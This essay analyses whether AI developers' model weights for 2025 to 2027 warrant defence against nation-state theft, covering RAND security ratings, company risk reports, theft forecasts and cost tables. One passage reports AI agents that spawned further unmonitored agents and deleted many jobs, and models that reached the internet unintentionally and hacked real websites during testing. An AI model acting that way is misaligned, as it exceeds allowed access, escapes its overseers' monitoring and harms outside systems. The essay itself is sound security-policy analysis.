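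OpenAI's requirement stayed in place after a dangerous model arrived, partly because the company could decide at that point what would satisfy it. In its August and September announcements, OpenAI did not specify which attackers the new weight protection should stop. If it had named them in 2025, as RAND does in its security levels, outsiders could have judged the four weeks of work against a standard.

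## Do the models of 2025 to 2027 already warrant defence against states?

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 without naming the attackers its new weight protection was meant to stop. Three months later, the *Financial Times* reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably stop a state. That report doesn't settle whether they need to. A company that is vulnerable to an intelligence service may have no model that the service would gain much by stealing, or it may have such a model but no way yet to protect it.

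### The December 2026 ratings

The *Financial Times* story appeared on 4 December. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. Reuters could not verify the story.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair when the question is whether security reaches SL3 or falls just short, because the answer depends on details an outsider cannot see, such as how many employees can reach the weights and how many exceptions the rules allow. A reviewer without access can rate security too low by missing a control, or too high by missing a flaw in one. The objection matters much less for SL4, because Anthropic's own reports show that it did not have full protection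 against states.

A rating just below SL3 would also fit Anthropic's written standard, which excludes some insiders whom SL3 covers.

Some of the coverage confused the companies' security rating with the level of security they need. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, calls SL3 the required standard, but RAND's scale sets no requirements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) adds that the rating applies to the companies, not their models. A single rating for a company can hide large differences between its models. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic did not require its ASL-3 protections for the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

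### What Anthropic concedes about states

Anthropic had described the same gap. Its February 2026 risk report excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" from its scope, along with the insiders and the few state-like groups Anthropic had already excluded in 2025. In 2025, Anthropic's reason for the exclusions was that it expected tests to confirm that a model like Opus 4 would not help such attackers do much more harm. In February 2026, its reason was instead that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

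The August 2026 risk report's appendix on weight security still excludes sophisticated insiders and states able to chain new zero-days from its scope, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary by a security specialist. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet defend against these attackers. It can speak with authority about its own defences, but it is judging its rivals from outside, as RAND was when it assessed Anthropic.

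The appendix also gives three reasons why theft is getting harder to stop. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from several providers, some of which have less mature security than others. Models improve faster than defences do, so attackers gain more quickly than defenders. Stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation are also making every legitimate way of extracting a model's abilities harder, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

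Anthropic lists ten controls, including those it introduced in 2025. Another requires staff with powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour, and another rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the attacker has stolen a valid password. These measures would frustrate many criminals. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but blacked them out, so the public does not know which controls are weaker than they sound.

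Two incidents from 2026 raise doubts about whether Anthropic would notice someone quietly stealing its model weights. In one, an employee whose AI use was unmonitored ran an agent on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, also unmonitored, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. In the other, as Mowshowitz recounts, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Neither incident involved the weights, and monitoring AI agents differs from watching for spies. But a patient attacker who took over an unmonitored employee's agents would have been just as hard to notice.

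Anthropic does run some models under much stronger security. Its February report lists versions of Claude for national security work that run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance and works from an accredited network. This shows that a developer can run a commercial model in a classified setting, but it does little to protect the weights. The most capable of these versions started from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also ran on ordinary commercial servers, so a thief would target those servers instead.

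### The case for defending current models

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, sees a mismatch between what AI companies say about risk and what they spend on security. She thinks they could do much more and "should frankly be required to". A company that warns governments about its models' hacking skills, or says its models may soon automate research, can hardly claim that no government would want those models. Her argument doesn't show how much more the companies should spend, and they could also remove the mismatch by toning down their warnings.

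Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, says they are not fully at SL3, a level far below what is needed to stop a state like China. She wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains and restrict employees' access. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments, which would help companies judge how likely a state is to attack.

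Neither of them names a model that already warrants defence against states, but Mowshowitz names Model 2, the internal model Anthropic disclosed in August. He writes that it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole it, and he objects that the company still takes only ASL-3 precautions for it.

Part of the case for defending these models against states is their hacking ability, which would already make Mythos useful to a state. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures*, 2026). His company sells such models, but he was arguing for more time for safety measures, which would slow its sales as well as its rivals'.

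AI has also changed who counts as a state-level attacker. Anthropic concluded in September that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If a criminal group of ten can use AI agents to do the work of the hundred people whom RAND assigns to a standard state operation, it will have some of a state's capabilities, but not its legal cover or its power to intercept communications. Even a developer that no government targets could then need some of SL4's defences against the criminals that SL3 was meant to stop.

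The models' research ability is a stronger reason to defend them against states, because a thief with enough chips would also gain the speed-up that AI has brought to Anthropic's research. A government that stole such a model could also let AI systems develop and improve themselves without adequate human supervision, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cautioned against on the day of the *Financial Times* story.

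The American government already treats unreleased models as a security matter. In *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, Constantin (2026) relays an Axios report that the NSA's oversight of such models works like "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If one government thinks a model is too dangerous to sell, others will probably want it, and blocking its release does not protect the weights.

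The last part of the case is that strong security takes years to build. This is a good reason to start the slow work now, but it would hold even if every current model were worthless to a state, so it isn't evidence that they need the protection.

### Two forecasts of theft

Two predictions that states would steal AI secrets are specific enough to compare with events. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence to China within 12 to 24 months. He meant research methods more than weights. The deadline passed in June 2026 without a publicly documented leak of that kind.

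The forecast may still have been right, since successful spying usually stays secret. But Chinese developers also made fast progress in ways that needed no spying. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. If DeepSeek worked out the method itself, keeping it secret gave OpenAI a lead of only a few months. Aschenbrenner's forecast about model capabilities has held up better. He thought it plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and Anthropic now plans for something close to that.

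In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China steals the weights of a fictional American company's best unreleased model in February 2027. A year earlier, the company is working towards SL3 and is still far from being able to defend against states. Chinese developers are about six months behind, and Chinese intelligence has to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one and risk finding stronger defences.

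The scenario sets the theft in February 2027, which has not yet come, but much of its setting is recognisable. The December ratings put the real companies at about the security level the fictional company was aiming for. In the scenario, AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027, whereas METR's figures for October 2026 imply a factor of about 1.6 for Anthropic's overall progress. The two measures differ somewhat, but the real speed-up appears to be most of a year behind the fictional one. The scenario works through one possible course of events rather than estimating the probability of a theft, so the absence of a theft in February would be little evidence about the danger later that year.

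### The case against

Hardly anyone argues outright that developers should leave today's models undefended against states. The case against defending them comes from people who each make part of it, and several of them favour better security in general.

For one thing, the thief would soon have had an equal model anyway. The August commentary describes GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, as freely available and as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June, so if this is right, the lead lasted about two months. In early 2025, Miles Brundage similarly estimated a gap of a few months between competitors.

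Stolen weights also become outdated quickly. Anthropic released six newer Claude models between Opus 4 in May 2025 and its February 2026 risk report. A state that stole Opus 4 on the day of its release would have had an outdated model within a year, and would have used up access to the company that it might never regain. This is a good argument about a single theft, but it fails against a thief who stays inside the network and takes each new version as it appears. It is also weaker for a research model, because the thief can use it to build the next one.

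States can also build their own models or rely on companies that distil American ones, which costs far less than a major intelligence operation. Not every government has these options. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions misuse tied to Russia, Iran and Yemen as well as China, and none of the first three has an AI industry like China's. Their governments can't realistically build their own models, although they can download whatever Chinese companies publish.

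Distillation may also become a poorer substitute. Anthropic tested its defences by training base models on transcripts from its own products, as a rival would, and measuring how much the models improved. The defences, which rewrite some of the reasoning a model shows, clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking. The results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

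*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security experts who spoke to the news site CyberScoop doubt that AI hacking is as dangerous as the strongest warnings suggest. They think that people can test AI models and largely control the risks with familiar security measures and policy choices. If they are right, a stolen hacking model does less harm, because well-run organisations can withstand its attacks. This reassurance applies more to companies that patch promptly than to the many that don't, and it doesn't extend to biology or research.

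Both sides accept that stronger security would burden developers. Rosen says the measures she wants could slow model development, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the ratings, warns that stronger security could cost the companies dearly. A developer that slows down too much could lose its lead even if nobody steals its weights. Mowshowitz gives this fear little weight, noting that OpenAI paused training runs for two weeks in 2026 and America did not lose to China. But a two-week pause is weak evidence about measures that would affect research every day for years.

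The worked example gives a rough idea of how much slowing a developer should accept. Suppose the developer is seven months ahead of a foreign rival and a theft would erase that lead. Moving to the higher level of security prevents 0.175 thefts a year, which saves about 1.2 months of lead a year. The developer would lose the same amount if security slowed its research by 10%. If a state were certain to attempt a theft every year, the saving would double and the developer could accept a slowdown of about 20%. These estimates count only the race with the rival. Any harm the thief does to other people with the model justifies a larger slowdown.

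### How far behind the open models are

Measurements of the lag are less dramatic than the comparison with GLM 5.3. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that leading Chinese models had trailed leading American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The open-weight lag may be shorter partly because some of the best open models in that period were American.

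In the worked example, the higher level of security cost 2*h* a year and was worth that cost only if the thief was at least a little over eleven months behind. The table applies these gaps to that example.

| Catch-up time | Value if a state tries every other year | Value if a state tries every year |
|---|---|---|
| Two months (GLM 5.3 and Mythos 5, in the commentary's opinion) | 0.35*h* | 0.7*h* |
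| Three months (open-weight models, 2025) | 0.5*h* | 1.05*h* |
| Seven months (Chinese models, average since 2023) | 1.2*h* | 2.45*h* |
| Fourteen months (Chinese models, widest gap) | 2.45*h* | 4.9*h* |

For an ordinary model, a gap of two or three months doesn't justify the cost of defence in either column. At seven months, the answer depends on how often a state would try to steal the weights. The invented costs and probabilities matter as much as the gaps, but the table shows why estimates of the gap that differ by only a few months can lead to different answers.

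There are three reasons to treat the short gaps with caution. First, the commentary assesses GLM 5.3 in passing and gives no test results. Second, published estimates compare models that people can use, whereas a spy would look for the best model inside the company. If that model is four months ahead of the best public one, a three-month gap becomes seven months. Third, rivals are probably this close partly because of distillation, which American agencies accuse Z.AI of using. If developers stop it, the gap should widen.

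People disagree about how far ahead the internal models are. Mowshowitz suspects that Model 2 is several releases ahead for Anthropic's own purposes. One of his readers replied that the company's wording sounded like a disappointing result, and that the small gain on its general index, worth about a month of progress, was probably representative. A one-month lead would make Model 2 barely more attractive to steal than the models on sale.

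### The facts that would settle it

Few of the disagreements are about values. Most would shrink if people knew a handful of numbers that are now secret, unmeasured or both.

| Fact in dispute | What would favour defence against states now | What people know at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The lead of the best internal models over what a state could otherwise get | About a year or more | Gaps between public models averaged three to seven months; internal leads are secret |
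| How much a stolen model would speed up the thief's research | A large speed-up on the thief's own chips | METR's figures imply about 1.6 times at Anthropic; nobody has measured it with fewer chips |
| The chance that a state tries in a given year | Close to certain | Intelligence agencies may know; the public record covers distillation and ordinary hacking |
| How much strong security slows research | Less than about a tenth | Monitoring raised OpenAI's computing needs for the monitored models by about 20%; nobody has reported results from a whole company at SL4 |
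| Whether a developer would notice a theft | Probably not | Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered AI agents' intrusions late |

The developers could give a government the first number privately. Rosen's proposal for sharing classified assessments would help with the third, and prototypes such as Anthropic's could supply the fourth.

Some disagreements would remain, because the harm may be impossible to estimate closely. Anthropic's August report treats a one-in-fifty chance per decade of a catastrophe from new biological weapons as a high estimate, and cites others as low as one in 20,000. Mowshowitz thinks even the high figure is too low. The two figures differ by a factor of 400, and they don't account for the further uncertainty about how much a stolen model would contribute.

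The difference is large enough to reverse the decision. Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If the figure is $200 billion a year, a one-in-fifty chance per decade, or about 0.2% a year, means expected damage of about $40 billion a year. Suppose that stolen models account for a tenth of this risk and that SL4 would prevent half of that tenth. SL4 would then be worth $2 billion a year. If the chance were one in 20,000 per decade, SL4 would be worth $5 million a year, less than the cost of a single building. Neither value includes hacking or research, and Anthropic expects that a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19.

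### Models of 2025

The case for defending the models of 2025 against states was weak. Opus 4 might have helped a novice with known weapons, but such help did not interest states with their own weapons programmes, and the model was far worse at hacking and research than later models. Rivals were three to seven months behind, so a comparable model should have been available elsewhere by about the end of the year. Anthropic reasonably chose a security standard for Opus 4 that was aimed at attackers other than states, leaving aside the question of how that standard treats insiders.

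Developers did have reason to start preparing in 2025. A developer that began a 24-month programme in June 2025 would have its defences in June 2027, in time for at least some of the models that may need them. It would have had to commit the money based on a forecast, because its own tests did not show a need for those defences.

### Models of 2026

The models of 2026 are harder to judge, and the answer depends on the model and the state. Mythos has hacking skills that an intelligence service would want, but Anthropic's staff reportedly expected similar abilities to become widely available between about October 2026 and October 2027. Protection against states would have been worth having until then, especially against those that can't build such a model themselves. Protection that arrives in 2028 will be too late for Mythos, though not for its successors.

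The case for defence against states is stronger for models that do research inside the companies, because a thief's gains from such a model compound. By METR's account, Anthropic's best models may already have passed the early-warning threshold in July. Model 2 probably warranted SL4 against China if it is as useful for research as Mowshowitz suspects, but it may not have if the reader who took it for a disappointment is right. The companies' own uncertainty is the best reason to have erred on the side of protection.

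This doesn't mean a developer could have had SL4 in July, but it could have kept fewer copies of its best internal models on fewer machines and given fewer people and agents access. Those steps take weeks and don't require agreement on whether a model needs SL4.

### Models of 2027

The case for defending against states is much stronger by 2027, if the developers' expectations are roughly right. Amodei warns of swarms of agents between March and September. Anthropic's roadmap allows for models that automate the work of large research teams from early 2027, before its main security goal is due. Such models would fit Anthropic's own description of models that need roughly SL4.

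The full recommendation covers insiders as well as foreign hackers. At this threshold, Anthropic wants developers to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's current standard does not cover even some insiders with far less power.

A developer that began a 24-month programme in December 2026 would finish in December 2028, after all the models of 2027. It could still change when it trains and uses its models. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has postponed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027, and that its staff must now wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. That is enough time to test a model, move copies of its weights offline and check who has access. Postponing the run helps more, but only if the company uses the time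 to improve its defences.

A shortage of computing power could still make a 2027 model less useful to a thief than to its owner. According to Constantin, the AI companies told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption if they had more computing power. A government that stole the weights would face the same shortage, and most governments would face a far worse one. The exceptions are the few states with very large data centres, and those states also have the most capable intelligence services.

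The answer for 2027 also depends on politics. Anthropic would not require developers inside a credible safety regime to treat each other as threats to their weights. A mutually verifiable agreement binding American and Chinese developers might therefore lower the protection a model needs, but negotiating one could easily take as long as building SL4.
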